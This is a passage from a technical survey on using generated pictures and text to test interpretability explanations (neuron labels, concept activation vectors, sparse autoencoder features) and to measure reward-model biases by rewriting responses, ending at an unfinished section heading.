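Other systems use generated pictures to check their explanations without adding such a correlation. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, label a neuron by using CLIP to find the text that best matches the photographs that activate it most. To evaluate the labels they adapted CoSy. They had Stable Diffusion 1.5 draw 40 pictures for every candidate label and computed the neuron's average activation on each set. A label's score is

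(its average − lowest average) / (highest average − lowest average)

so it is 1 if no other candidate activates the neuron more. In the last layer of one network, with ImageNet class names as candidates, SemanticLens scored 0.75 on average and random labels 0.06. In an early layer the figures were 0.58 and 0.48. Dreyer and colleagues suspect that the candidate labels did not suit the early neurons, whose responses to the best and worst labels then differed little.

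Comparing the candidates with each other removes the need for control photographs, but an explanation that is too narrow can still score highest. If the pets neuron responded a little more strongly to dogs than to cats, "dog" would outscore "pet". Dreyer and colleagues did not test how the neurons respond to unusual examples of their labels.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, use generated pictures to reject explanations as well as to score them:

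1. They select neurons with a clear preference, whose activation at the 99th percentile of real photographs is at least ten times the median.
2. They group the parts of photographs that activate a neuron most, and use CLIP to suggest two concepts for each group.
3. They generate pictures of each concept and compute the activation rate, which is the share of pictures that activate the neuron more than 99% of real photographs do.
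4. They discard the concepts with a below-average activation rate.

For one neuron, the concept "small round beards" had an activation rate of 26%, and "curly dense coat" had a rate of 98%. Grouping the photographs lets a neuron have several explanations, which should help with cases like the pets neuron. But the activation rate is a hit rate, and you can't tell from it whether a group is missing.

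Across one network, the average activation rate was 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect, the best earlier method. Discarding the low rates necessarily raises the average, which was 73% without that step. Some of the remaining lead may come from leaving out neurons that are hard to explain.

The activation rate is also limited as evidence about real photographs, because its definition counts only 1% of them as activating the neuron. The hit rate of "curly dense coat" could be 98% on real photographs only if about 1% of them or fewer showed such a coat. If 4% did, it could not be above 25%, and the high rate on generated pictures would mean that they activate the neuron far more often than ordinary examples do. For common concepts, a high activation rate therefore suggests that the pictures are unusually clear examples.

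Ji and colleagues tested an unfamiliar kind of picture by using a network trained on satellite photographs. Its average activation rate was 75%, compared with 84% for a scene network. They attributed the lower rate to the generated pictures looking very different from aerial ones. The test checked the generator's limits but did not include unusual examples of a concept.

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, apply generated pictures to whole classifiers and object detectors. Their system, SAIA, is a language model that runs experiments to find out which attributes a classifier relies on. It reported, for example, that a detector for self-driving cars relies on crosswalks to recognise pedestrians. SAIA then checks its own conclusion:

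1. A separate language model writes ten prompts for pictures that should score high, which show the object with the attribute, and ten for pictures that should score low, which show the object without it.
2. A text-to-image model draws the pictures and the classifier scores them.
3. If the two groups' scores are too close, SAIA revises its conclusion and runs more experiments, for up to ten rounds.

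This design has two advantages over CoSy. Both groups are generated, so shared artefacts should largely cancel out, and the prompts deliberately vary everything except the attribute. But the prompts still depend on the conclusion being tested. For example, if SAIA concludes that a detector prefers wooden benches, the second group must show benches made of other materials, but none of them has to be on a beach.

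Li and colleagues tested this weakness with ten artificial detectors that relied on two attributes each. Five detectors needed both attributes at once, such as a wooden bench on a beach, and SAIA found both attributes for four of them. The other five needed only one of the two, and SAIA found both for one of them. They think SAIA tends to stop once it has found one attribute. This is the same error as explaining the pets neuron as "dog". Five detectors of each type are too few for a precise comparison.

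Of the three systems, SAIA comes closest to a test with unusual examples. Li and colleagues built some detectors with dependencies that rarely occur in practice, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly when a man wears the apron. SAIA's conclusions predicted these detectors' scores less well than those of detectors with more familiar dependencies, although the predictions improved over successive rounds. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model's expectations limit which explanations it considers, and add that poor pictures of rare concepts can make the system less reliable. The experiment does not measure whether an explanation that passes on ordinary pictures also holds for unusual ones.

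## Building concept vectors from generated pictures

Researchers also use generated pictures to locate a concept inside a network. CoSy starts from a neuron and uses pictures to test a description of it. To build a concept vector, a researcher starts from a concept such as stripes, collects pictures of it, and computes the direction in the network's activations that corresponds to the concept. These pictures define "stripes" for every later measurement that uses the vector, so any bias in them becomes part of the definition.

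### From pictures to an importance score

A layer of a network turns each picture into a list of activations, which is a point in a space with many dimensions. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, collected pictures of a concept, in some experiments only 30, along with a set of random pictures. They trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups of points and took the direction perpendicular to its boundary, which they called a concept activation vector. A simpler method gives a similar vector:

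v = average activations on concept pictures − average activations on other pictures

The researcher can use the vector to test whether the concept matters for a class. For each picture of a zebra, the researcher calculates whether moving the activations slightly along v would raise the network's score for "zebra". The TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score is the fraction of the class's pictures for which it would. A TCAV score near 1 means that stripes almost always raise the network's score for "zebra", a score near 0 means that they almost always lower it, and 0.5 means that they have no consistent effect.

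The TCAV score counts only whether the class score rises, so it can't distinguish a vital concept from a marginal one. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, measure the size of the effect:

1. Average the vector over all positions in the picture, which leaves one weight for each of the layer's channels.
2. Use these weights to map where the concept appears in a picture of the class.
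3. Divide the credit for the class score among the layer's activations.
4. Add up the credit at the places and in the channels that match the concept.

The average over many pictures of the class is the concept's importance, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Real and generated pictures compared

In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) tested whether generated pictures can replace real ones in this method. They collected 3,860 real pictures of 41 concepts, including textures, materials and objects, and had three generators draw 200 pictures of each concept. They computed each vector as a difference of averages in the last two convolutional layers of four ImageNet classifiers, using the same negative pictures for the real and generated sets. They also paired each concept with a relevant class, such as stripes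 with zebras.

The table gives averages over all the concepts. The importance column averages the scores that Astolfi and colleagues list for each concept.

| Source of concept pictures | Cosine similarity to real vector | CLIP similarity within a concept | Importance | Fall in importance after removing the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | – | 0.74 | 0.071 | 0.031 |
| Flux 1.1 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.043 | 0.016 |
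| GPT-Image-1 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.032 | 0.013 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.039 | 0.016 |

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The values here correspond to an angle of about 55 degrees. If the real and synthetic vectors are equally long, the average real picture of a concept is almost as far from the average generated picture as either is from the average negative picture.

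The generated pictures of a concept were also more alike than the real ones. CLIP similarity between real and generated pictures averaged 0.67 to 0.71, close to the 0.74 among real pictures, so most of the generated pictures were probably recognisable examples of their concept, though they covered a narrower range.

Astolfi and colleagues measured stability by drawing two non-overlapping sets of equal size from the pictures of one concept and comparing the vectors from the two sets. The vectors agreed more closely when the sets were larger, and at every size those from generated pictures agreed more closely than those from real ones.

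### Stability from sameness

Kim and colleagues' test for meaningless vectors relies on agreement between repeated estimates, which researchers usually treat as a sign of reliability. They recompute the vector, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and accept a concept only if its average TCAV score differs significantly from 0.5. Because the concept pictures stay the same, a vector built from 200 near-copies of one picture could pass.

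A short calculation shows what agreement depends on. Let d be the distance between the average activations on concept pictures and on other pictures, and let s² be the total variance of the activations among the concept pictures. If two vectors come from separate sets of n concept pictures and share the same negatives, their cosine similarity is roughly

d² / (d² + s²/n)

Suppose d² is 1 for both real and generated pictures, while s² is 10 for the real ones and 4 for the generated ones. With 25 pictures in each set, the similarity is 0.71 for real pictures and 0.86 for generated ones. With 100 pictures in each set, the similarities rise to 0.91 and 0.96.

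The generated sets agree more at both sizes, as they did in the experiment, but the formula does not depend on whether the vector points in the right direction. More pictures only bring the vector closer to the generator's own average. If that average is 55 degrees from the right direction, the vector will be very stable but 55 degrees off. Sameness among the pictures can make a vector look too precise, just as a small effective sample size can make a test score look too precise.

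Adding random pictures has the same limitation. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) proves that when the concept pictures are fixed, the total variance of a difference-of-averages vector equals the variance of the random pictures' activations divided by the number of random pictures. Doubling that number therefore halves the vector's variance, whether or not the concept pictures are representative.

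Comparing generators can reveal errors that one generator makes consistently. For the concept "cloister", the vectors from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux had similarities of 0.89 and 0.85 to the real vector, but the one from GPT-Image-1 had only 0.39. For "chequered", Flux was the outlier, at 0.22 compared with 0.59 and 0.66 for the other two. But generators that agree can still be wrong, because they may share a bias.

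### Other reasons for the different direction

Low variety in the generated pictures accounts well for the stability of the synthetic vectors, but other factors could explain why these vectors point in a different direction from the real ones. The results cover only three generators and show no clear link between variety and this difference in direction. GPT-Image-1's pictures were the least varied and Flux's the most, yet GPT-Image-1's vectors were no further from the real ones than Flux's.

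One possible cause is that generated pictures share a visual style. If the negatives are photographs, as in most of De Santis and colleagues' experiments, subtracting their average does not remove the differences between generated pictures and photographs from the vector. A shared style would also increase d in the formula, making the vectors agree more. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) warns that vectors can depend strongly on the rather arbitrary choice of non-concept pictures.

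In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde and colleagues (2025) propose vectors that capture only the concept's own signal. De Santis and colleagues note that the difference of averages is mathematically equivalent to this method. But neither can remove a style that appears in every concept picture and in no negative. Using negatives from the same generator should cancel much of that style.

The prompts are another possible cause. Astolfi and colleagues used one template for textures, requesting a close-up in which the concept should "fill the frame or dominate the image", and one for objects, requesting minimal background distractions. The results therefore reflect these prompts as well as the generators, and more varied prompts might have produced better vectors. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) reports that a vector can depend on where in the picture the concept appears, so composition can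 matter. Averaging over positions, as Visual-TCAV does, should reduce that problem.

Similarity also varied with the source of the real pictures. These figures average Astolfi and colleagues' results over the three generators:

| Source of real pictures | Concepts | Real pictures per concept | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 10 | 50 | 0.64 |
| Describable Textures Dataset | 13 | 120 | 0.58 |
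| Flickr Material Database | 10 | 100 | 0.52 |
| Search engines | 8 | 100 | 0.46 |

The smallest real sets had the highest similarity, so random error from small sets doesn't explain this pattern. The Flickr pictures show materials in more varied lighting and scenes than the texture pictures, so their lower similarity fits the idea that close-ups miss some of the variety. The search-engine concepts include "fin" and "cast iron", for which no generator exceeded 0.32. Astolfi and colleagues paired "fin" with a fish, but a prompt that gives only the word could produce other kinds of fin.

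The real pictures may also be biased. Kim and colleagues built a vector from ImageNet pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three closest matches were pinstripes, perhaps because of the executives' suits and ties. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) computed vectors for the same 32 concepts from two collections of real photographs. The vectors identified their concepts well within their own collections, with an average AUC above 0.85, but their average cosine similarity across collections was only 0.078. This similarity isn't directly comparable with 0.54 to 0.59, because the networks, concepts and negatives differed. But it shows that a vector from real pictures is not necessarily correct. A fairer standard would be the similarity between vectors from two independently collected real sets, with everything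 else the same. Astolfi and colleagues only compared real pictures from the same set.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers was more favourable to generated pictures. In *Towards Synthetic Concept Activation Vectors via Generative Models*, Campi, De Santis and colleagues (2025) used older generators, discarded faulty pictures, and concluded that generated pictures can produce faithful vectors, particularly for simple concepts such as textures. For each of three unmodified generators, similarity to the real vectors averaged about 0.7 across 34 concepts. The more favourable result with older generators resembles the decline that Adamkiewicz and colleagues found in newer ones, but differences in the prompts and filtering could also explain it.

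Campi and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a few real pictures of each concept, which raised the average similarity from 0.69 to 0.78. Similarity rose from 0.32 to 0.93 for "pen" and from 0.48 to 0.92 for "striped", but only from 0.40 to 0.48 for "sphere", and it fell from 0.85 to 0.75 for "steeple". The fine-tuned model's pictures are still generated, so traces common to all its output probably weren't the main problem for "pen" and "striped". But if the few real pictures came from the set used for comparison, the model may have learned that set's peculiarities along with the concept.

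### The effect on importance scores

A concept vector built from generated pictures can point in a different direction from one built from real pictures and still lead to similar conclusions. In Astolfi and colleagues' study, replacing real pictures with generated ones changed the importance scores by only about 0.04 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of the order of the concepts was also preserved. Across the 41 concepts, importance scores from generated and real pictures had a correlation of 0.79 for GPT-Image-1, 0.77 for Flux and 0.64 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. A researcher who only wants to know roughly which concepts matter most could often use generated pictures.

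But 0.04 is more than half of 0.071, the average score from real pictures. For 28 of the concepts, all three generators gave a lower score than the real pictures. Visual-TCAV's scale may explain part of this, because it measures how strongly a concept appears in a class picture relative to the concept pictures. For example, if the typical strength of "striped" is 1 in random pictures, 3 in pictures of zebras and 5 in real pictures of stripes, the zebras get (3 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. If generated close-ups of stripes have a strength of 9, the zebras get (3 − 1) / (9 − 1) = 0.25. Very clear examples could therefore halve a concept's importance even if the vector pointed in the right direction.

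The same effect could explain the results of the removal test. Astolfi and colleagues used GPT-Image-1 to edit each concept out of the class pictures, for example by removing the grass around a golf ball, and then recomputed its importance. Importance fell by 0.031 (44% of the original score) with real concept pictures and by 0.013 to 0.016 (37% to 41%) with generated ones. They interpret the smaller fall as a sign that the generated pictures don't capture the same meaning, but since the percentages are similar, most of the difference comes from the lower starting scores.

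The edits seem to have removed something relevant, because larger falls in importance tended to accompany larger falls in the classifier's probability for the class (a rank correlation of 0.66). The similar percentages are also weak evidence against style as the main cause. Editing probably adds some traces of a generator to the class pictures, so if the synthetic vectors mostly represented a generated look, importance should have fallen by a much smaller percentage than with real concept pictures.

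For single concepts, real and generated pictures can give very different results. The importance of "spotted" for Dalmatians fell from 0.171 with real pictures to between 0.018 and 0.032 with generated ones. TCAV scores can even support the opposite conclusion. With real pictures, "woven" had a score of 0.05 for overskirts, which means that it counted against the class. Pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 gave the same score, but those from Flux and GPT-Image-1 gave 0.63 and 0.61, which would suggest that "woven" favours the class. These two scores varied widely between networks and layers, so a researcher who examined only one network could have reached either conclusion.

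## Testing language-model features with generated text

Researchers also describe the internal units of language models in words, then test the descriptions on text that another model writes. Most of this work now concerns sparse autoencoder features, which come from a large learned dictionary. A feature's activation is zero at nearly every token of a text. If a feature's description is "apologies", its hit rate is the share of apologies that activate it.

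The measured hit rate depends on how the test texts are made. Texts written from a feature's description tend to be stock examples, which can make the description look better than it is. Writing texts from the feature's own examples avoids errors in the description, but it can't reveal kinds of text that the feature always misses.

### How a feature gets its description

Dictionaries can have millions of features, so language models write the descriptions. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) ran a network on 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they then showed another model 40 short excerpts with the activating tokens marked and asked it to describe the pattern.

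Many researchers choose the excerpts with the highest activations. If a feature is active in 10,000 places, the top 40 are the most extreme 0.4%. For an apology feature, these might all be effusive apologies.

Paulo and colleagues compared descriptions of features based on the top activating excerpts with descriptions based on excerpts from the whole activation range. They had a model use each description to tell activating excerpts from others, with the activating ones drawn equally from each tenth of the feature's range. Descriptions based on the top excerpts were more specific and better at rejecting unrelated text, but they missed more of the weaker activations, which a test on only the strongest excerpts would not have shown. Descriptions based on the whole range covered more but were sometimes too broad. Some researchers now combine top excerpts with excerpts from across the range.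 *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, uses up to ten top excerpts and five from each quarter of the range.

### An early test in both directions

Before sparse autoencoders became common, researchers described single neurons in the same way. In 2023, OpenAI published explanations that GPT-4 had written for about 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Each had a score for how well GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activations from the explanation. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, took 300 explanations with scores of at least 0.8 and tested them in two directions:

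- GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and wrote a sentence around each. The hit rate averaged 0.64.
- The researchers searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether these fitted the explanation. The share that did was the explained share, which averaged 0.50.

Oikarinen and colleagues later recommended the same mix of generated and real data for pictures.

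The F1 scores averaged 0.56 and were almost uncorrelated with GPT-4's own scores (−0.1). Each GPT-4 score used only ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001", and one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001". The chance that any of the five random excerpts contains "2001" is about 0.5%, so the error would almost always go unnoticed. Generating sentences for both years would expose it immediately, because the neuron would be inactive on the sentences containing only "2001".

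Some errors followed a pattern. One neuron explained as "days of the week" was active on days only when they followed the word "on", and it was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" in that position. If the generator had written only sentences such as "We met on Tuesday", this explanation would have had a perfect hit rate. Huang and colleagues also removed ambiguous sentences from the tests, which made the labels more reliable but probably excluded some borderline examples.

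### Writing new texts from a feature's examples

A low hit rate in such a test can mean that the description is wrong or that the unit is unreliable. To separate the two, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, left the description out. Their test has four steps:

1. Search 2 million tokens of text for places where the feature is active, and keep the activating token with ten tokens on either side.
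2. Choose 15 of these excerpts, consisting of the ten with the highest activations and five sampled with weights that favour stronger activations.
3. Show the excerpts to GPT-4.1-mini with the activating tokens marked, and ask for new texts that share their common traits and vary in the same ways.
4. Run the network on ten new texts and compute the share that activates the feature.

Tian and colleagues call this share the feature's sensitivity. It measures how often the feature activates on texts that resemble its known examples. In early trials, adding an automatically written description of the feature to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate it. After reading some of the texts, they attributed this to descriptions that were too general or imprecise.

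They sampled 10,000 features from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. They kept the 2,061 features that had at least 15 activating excerpts and still activated on at least 90% of the shortened excerpts. Most of these had high hit rates, but the rates covered the whole range from 0 to 1.

Features that looked easy to interpret could still be unreliable. Of the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a hit rate of 0.5 or less, and 23 (2%) had a hit rate of 0.2 or less. Reading a feature's activating examples, the usual way of judging it, would not have identified these cases.

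To check whether features had failed to activate because the generated texts were poor, human annotators compared single texts with a feature's activating examples, without knowing where each text came from. Of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their feature, they rated 79% as indistinguishable from the examples and only one as unrelated. They rated 83% of 24 real activating texts as indistinguishable. Most of the misses therefore seem to be failures of the features rather than of the texts, at least for the easily interpreted features in this check.

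The generated texts were slightly repetitive. Of pairs of generated texts, 27.9% shared a run of at least two tokens, compared with 18.0% of pairs of real examples. This measure compares only wording, so it could miss a narrower range of meanings, which Karouzos and colleagues found in generated stories. The texts from one request can also all fail to activate the feature. Eight easily interpreted features had a hit rate of zero, and for three of them the cause may be that the generated texts began with the words meant to activate the feature, with no context before them.

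Because the test starts mostly from a feature's strongest examples, a low score is stronger evidence than a high one. A feature that is inactive on new texts much like its strongest examples is clearly unreliable. But if a feature is active only on stock apologies, its examples will be stock apologies, and the model will write more of them, so the score will be high. Tian and colleagues write that the test works as if the feature had a perfect description that covered such examples and "nothing broader".

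Hit rates were lower in larger dictionaries, averaging 0.92 to 0.94 in those with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million. The decline also appeared in smaller dictionaries of seven different designs. It remained when the researchers adjusted for how often features were active and when they changed the cut-off for shortened excerpts.

The cause of the decline is less clear. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied a design that keeps only the k highest-scoring features for each input. They measured how often a feature stayed active when a text was paraphrased. For features active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the average rate from 0.645 to 0.497, while quadrupling the dictionary's size hardly changed it. Many features were only just above the cut-off, so a small change in wording could push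 them below it. Tian and colleagues instead found higher hit rates in dictionaries with more active features, perhaps because they studied other designs and much larger dictionaries.

### Writing texts from a description

Other tests use texts generated from the description alone. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses such texts both to train a model that describes features and to test its descriptions. In training, the model proposes six descriptions of a feature, and another model writes four texts for each. A description's score is the highest activation that any of its four texts produces, so a description with one text that activates the feature strongly scores higher than one with four texts that activate it moderately.

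For the main test, GPT-5.4-mini writes ten sentences per description. The prompt specifies sentences that "activate this feature HIGHLY" and "unambiguously match the feature description", with varied contexts, phrasings and aspects of the pattern. But for a feature described as apologies, a sarcastic apology is ambiguous almost by definition, and an indirect one might activate the feature only weakly, so a model that follows the prompt would leave both out. The sentences would vary in what the apology is for, such as a late parcel or a broken vase. Typicality bias may make them even less varied.

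A second, even more restrictive prompt specifies five sentences that contain words from the description and interpret it literally, "without trying to generalize", and five completely unrelated sentences. The description passes if the first five have a higher average activation than the unrelated five. For "apologies", the test might compare "Please accept my apologies" with a sentence about volcanoes. A description that was much too broad or too narrow could easily pass.

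Generated text can activate a feature more strongly than any real example on record. For a feature related to the programming language Dart, one generated sentence packed with Dart terms produced an activation of 135.5. The highest value recorded on Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring features, was 80.6.

The main test counts a sentence as a success only if its activation exceeds half of the recorded maximum, so its scores may be lower than ordinary hit rates. On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, 46% of sentences generated from SAEExplainer's descriptions succeeded, compared with 21% for Neuronpedia's default descriptions.

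The new descriptions also helped people predict activations. Three annotators read a description and chose which of two similar texts activated the feature. On average, they were right for 43.7 of 50 features with the new descriptions and 31 with the default ones. The activating text was always a strong example, so this test too gives little evidence about weaker ones. He and colleagues acknowledge that optimising for the highest activation captures less of a feature's broader meaning.

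### Stock apologies and other apologies

Suppose a researcher wants to test a feature described as "apologies". The percentages in this table are invented:

| Kind of apology | Example | Share in real text | Share in generated text | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | "I'm so sorry for the late reply." | 50% | 90% | 98% |
| Indirect | "I should have told you, and that's on me." | 25% | 8% | 40% |
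| Sarcastic | "Well, pardon me for having a job." | 10% | 1% | 70% |
| Quoted | "The mayor said she regretted the remark." | 15% | 1% | 60% |

The overall hit rate is 93% on the generated texts but 75% on real apologies. With only ten generated sentences, the chance that none is sarcastic is about 90%, so the researcher would probably overlook sarcastic apologies.

Testing the four kinds separately is more informative. The low rate for indirect apologies suggests the feature responds mainly to set phrases such as "sorry" and "pardon me". The researcher can check this with texts that use the same words without apologising, such as "the house was in a sorry state". If these texts also activate the feature, "set phrases of apology" would be a better description.

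One of the sarcastic examples, "Pardon me for having a job", is worded as an apology but is really a complaint. The feature should be active on it if the description refers to wording, but not if it refers to the act of apologising. For the test to be valid, the researcher has to decide which is meant before counting hits and misses.

### Agents that look for counterexamples

Some researchers ask language models to write the difficult cases. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats a feature's description as a hypothesis and adversarial inputs as a way to find its limits. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, did this for features that appear to represent reasoning because they are more active on worked solutions than on other text.

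They first inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature, such as "wait", into text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, this activated 45% to 90% of the features. For the remaining features, a language model wrote counterexamples of two kinds:

- texts without reasoning that imitated its style or structure and activated the feature
- paraphrases of the feature's strongest examples that kept the reasoning but no longer activated the feature

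No feature passed all the tests. This is strong evidence against describing the features simply as "reasoning", but a search for failures doesn't show how often they would fail on ordinary text. Ma and colleagues also set a strict standard, under which changes in vocabulary and tone should make little difference.

An agent can also use such tests to improve a description. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) have an agent write 12 texts that should activate a feature and 12 matched texts that should not. The agent then uses the errors to revise the description. One feature's first description was about understanding technology and troubleshooting. The revised versions added that the texts were in informal French.

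A revised description ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures overstate the benefit of revision, because up to four revised descriptions competed with one original. With four revisions, a random ranking would put a revised description first 80% of the time. The agent also writes the test texts from the description under test, so a narrow description may get an easier test.

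Letting an agent design its own experiments doesn't always help. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) studied the related problem of explaining the parts of a network that carry out a known task. On six tasks, an agent that chose its own prompts and experiments did about as well as a model that received a fixed set of results and answered once.

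### Finding the cause of a miss

When a generated text fails to activate a feature, the fault may lie with the generator, the description or the feature. Three checks can usually separate them:

1. Ask people whether the text fits the description, without telling them the result. If it doesn't, the generator is at fault.
2. If it does, generate new texts from the feature's activating examples and leave the description out. If these activate the feature and the earlier ones did not, the description is probably too broad or simply wrong.
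3. If the new texts also fail, ask people to compare them with the activating examples. If people can't tell them apart, the feature is probably unreliable.

A researcher should also check that the text provides enough context before concluding that the feature is at fault. In Tian and colleagues' study, about 30% of the generated texts had five or fewer tokens before the words meant to activate the feature, and these texts failed more often. Adding an opening sentence to a failed text would test whether too little context caused the failure.

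Another possible cause is feature absorption, where a general feature stays inactive because a more specific one has taken its place. For example, a mathematics feature may be inactive on algebra because the dictionary has a separate algebra feature. An "apologies" feature could likewise miss quoted apologies if the dictionary has a separate feature for them. The network would still represent quoted apologies, but the researcher would have to test both features together to see this.

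These checks explain misses, but stock examples cause too few misses. Comparing generated texts with real ones can reveal this problem. *FADE* (2025) scores a description both on texts generated from it and on existing text. If the generated texts reliably activate the feature but real texts that fit the description often don't, the generated texts are probably too typical. The comparison works only if the real texts include unusual cases, and *FADE* may remove some of them. According to *Semantic Regexes* (2025), a judge model rates how well each real text matches the description as 0, 1 or 2, and the evaluation discards every text rated 1.

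## Testing reward models with rewritten responses

A reward model gives each response a single score without explaining it. To test whether it favours length, flattery or confidence, researchers need pairs of responses that differ only in the attribute being tested. They make these pairs by having a language model rewrite a response, for example to make it longer without changing anything else. But the rewriting model also changes other things, often towards its own usual style, and those changes may affect the score.

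Rewriting each response twice can cancel many of these side effects. The result then shows how the reward model scores text in the rewriter's style and may not hold for unusual text.

### Rewriting twice

The simplest way to test how an attribute affects reward is to compare the average reward of existing responses with and without it. However, the difference also includes the effects of anything that tends to accompany the attribute. If negative film reviews contain more typos than positive ones, a reward model that penalizes only typos will appear to penalize negative reviews.

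Comparing each response with a rewrite of itself keeps the topic the same but doesn't fully solve the problem. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever attribute it was supposed to change. A comparison of the original with the rewrite therefore includes the value of the corrections. Their solution is to compare two rewrites:

1. Ask the rewriter to remove the attribute from a response that has it.
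2. Ask it to put the attribute back into the new version.
3. Subtract the reward of the version without the attribute from the reward of the restored version.

For a response that lacks the attribute, the rewriter adds it and then removes it again. The estimated effect is the average difference over all responses.

Let R(y) be the reward of response y, Re(y, 1) a rewrite of y that has the attribute, and Re(y, 0) a rewrite that lacks it. For a response that has the attribute, the two ways of estimating its effect are

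one rewrite: R(y) − R(Re(y, 0))

two rewrites: R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

The side effects cancel if the rewriter makes the same kinds of unrequested change in both directions, and if the value of those changes to the reward model does not depend on the attribute. In that case the reward has the form

R = f(w, z) + g(s)

where w is the attribute, z stands for features that the rewriter leaves alone, such as the topic, and s for features that it may change, such as spelling. Both rewrites have the same average g(s), so subtracting one from the other leaves f(1, z) − f(0, z), the effect of the attribute. The rewriter can change a great deal without biasing this estimate.

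### A worked example

To check the method, Reber and colleagues chose an attribute that should make no difference to a reward model, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. They then added typos only to the reviews that did. These are the rewards for two of the reviews, the first with typos in 30% of its words:

| Original review | Original | Rewritten once | Rewritten twice |
|---|---|---|---|
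| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant, no added typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

The two reviews give three different estimates of the effect of starting with a vowel:

- Comparing the originals gives −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4.
- Comparing each original with one rewrite gives −2.0 for the review with typos and 0 for the other, or −1.0 on average.
- Comparing the two rewrites gives 0 and −0.1, or −0.05 on average.

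The full experiment showed the same pattern. As the researchers added more typos, the estimates from originals and from single rewrites fell further below zero, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to zero.

The second rewrite matters less when the rewriter's side effects have little influence on the score. In another test, Reber and colleagues measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, whose scores should not depend on length. They made long reviews increasingly likely to be positive. Comparing the original reviews then showed a large false effect of length, but single rewrites gave an estimate only slightly below zero.

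For actual reward models, the estimated effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much larger when comparing original responses than with double rewriting, and the effect of sentiment was smaller. Reber and colleagues suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of comparing unmatched responses. They also publish the rewards for eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations. With a single rewrite, the longer version scored higher all eight times, by 0.019 on average. With two rewrites, it scored higher five times and lower three times, and its average advantage fell to 0.002. Eight answers are too few to measure the bias, but nearly all of the apparent preference for length in this sample came from comparing people's text with GPT-4o's.

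### Effects measured in the rewriter's style

Double rewriting compares two texts that GPT-4o has already tidied, and assumes that the effects of the tidying and the attribute on the reward simply add. This assumption fails if the attribute affects the reward differently in untidy text. Suppose extra length adds 0.2 to the reward of a polished response and 1.0 to that of a rough one, and 40% of real responses are rough. The average effect on real responses is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.52. If the rewriter polishes every response, double rewriting gives 0.2, and using more responses doesn't change this.

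Rewriters can also exaggerate the attribute. In one of Reber and colleagues' examples, an answer recommending bouillabaisse as a seafood soup was labelled "negative" although it was friendly enough. Its reward was 0.100. The positive rewrite, which called the soup "wonderful", scored 0.102, and the rewrite back to negative, which called it "disappointing", scored 0.051. The measured effect was therefore 0.002 with the single rewrite and 0.052 with the double rewrite. The double rewrite measured how an obvious complaint changed the reward, but the original answer contained no such complaint. Reber and colleagues recognise that sentiment is poorly defined for some texts, and they read samples to find such cases.

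Side effects that occur in only one direction do not cancel either. A rewriter that lengthens an answer has to add material, which may be jargon, examples or extra facts. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) deals with side effects differently, by training a representation of attributes such as length on controlled rewrites. It includes a separate term for changes that the rewrites have in common, so it too can remove only the side effects they share.

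The measured bias also depends on the prompts. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, measured how much list formatting raised the reward from Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model. The average effect was 0.02 (with a margin of error of 0.14) over 512 varied prompts, but 2.30 over 64 generated requests for how-to guides. A researcher whose generator wrote mostly how-to questions would report a strong bias towards lists, although preferring lists may be reasonable for such questions.

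### Flattery, fluff and fog

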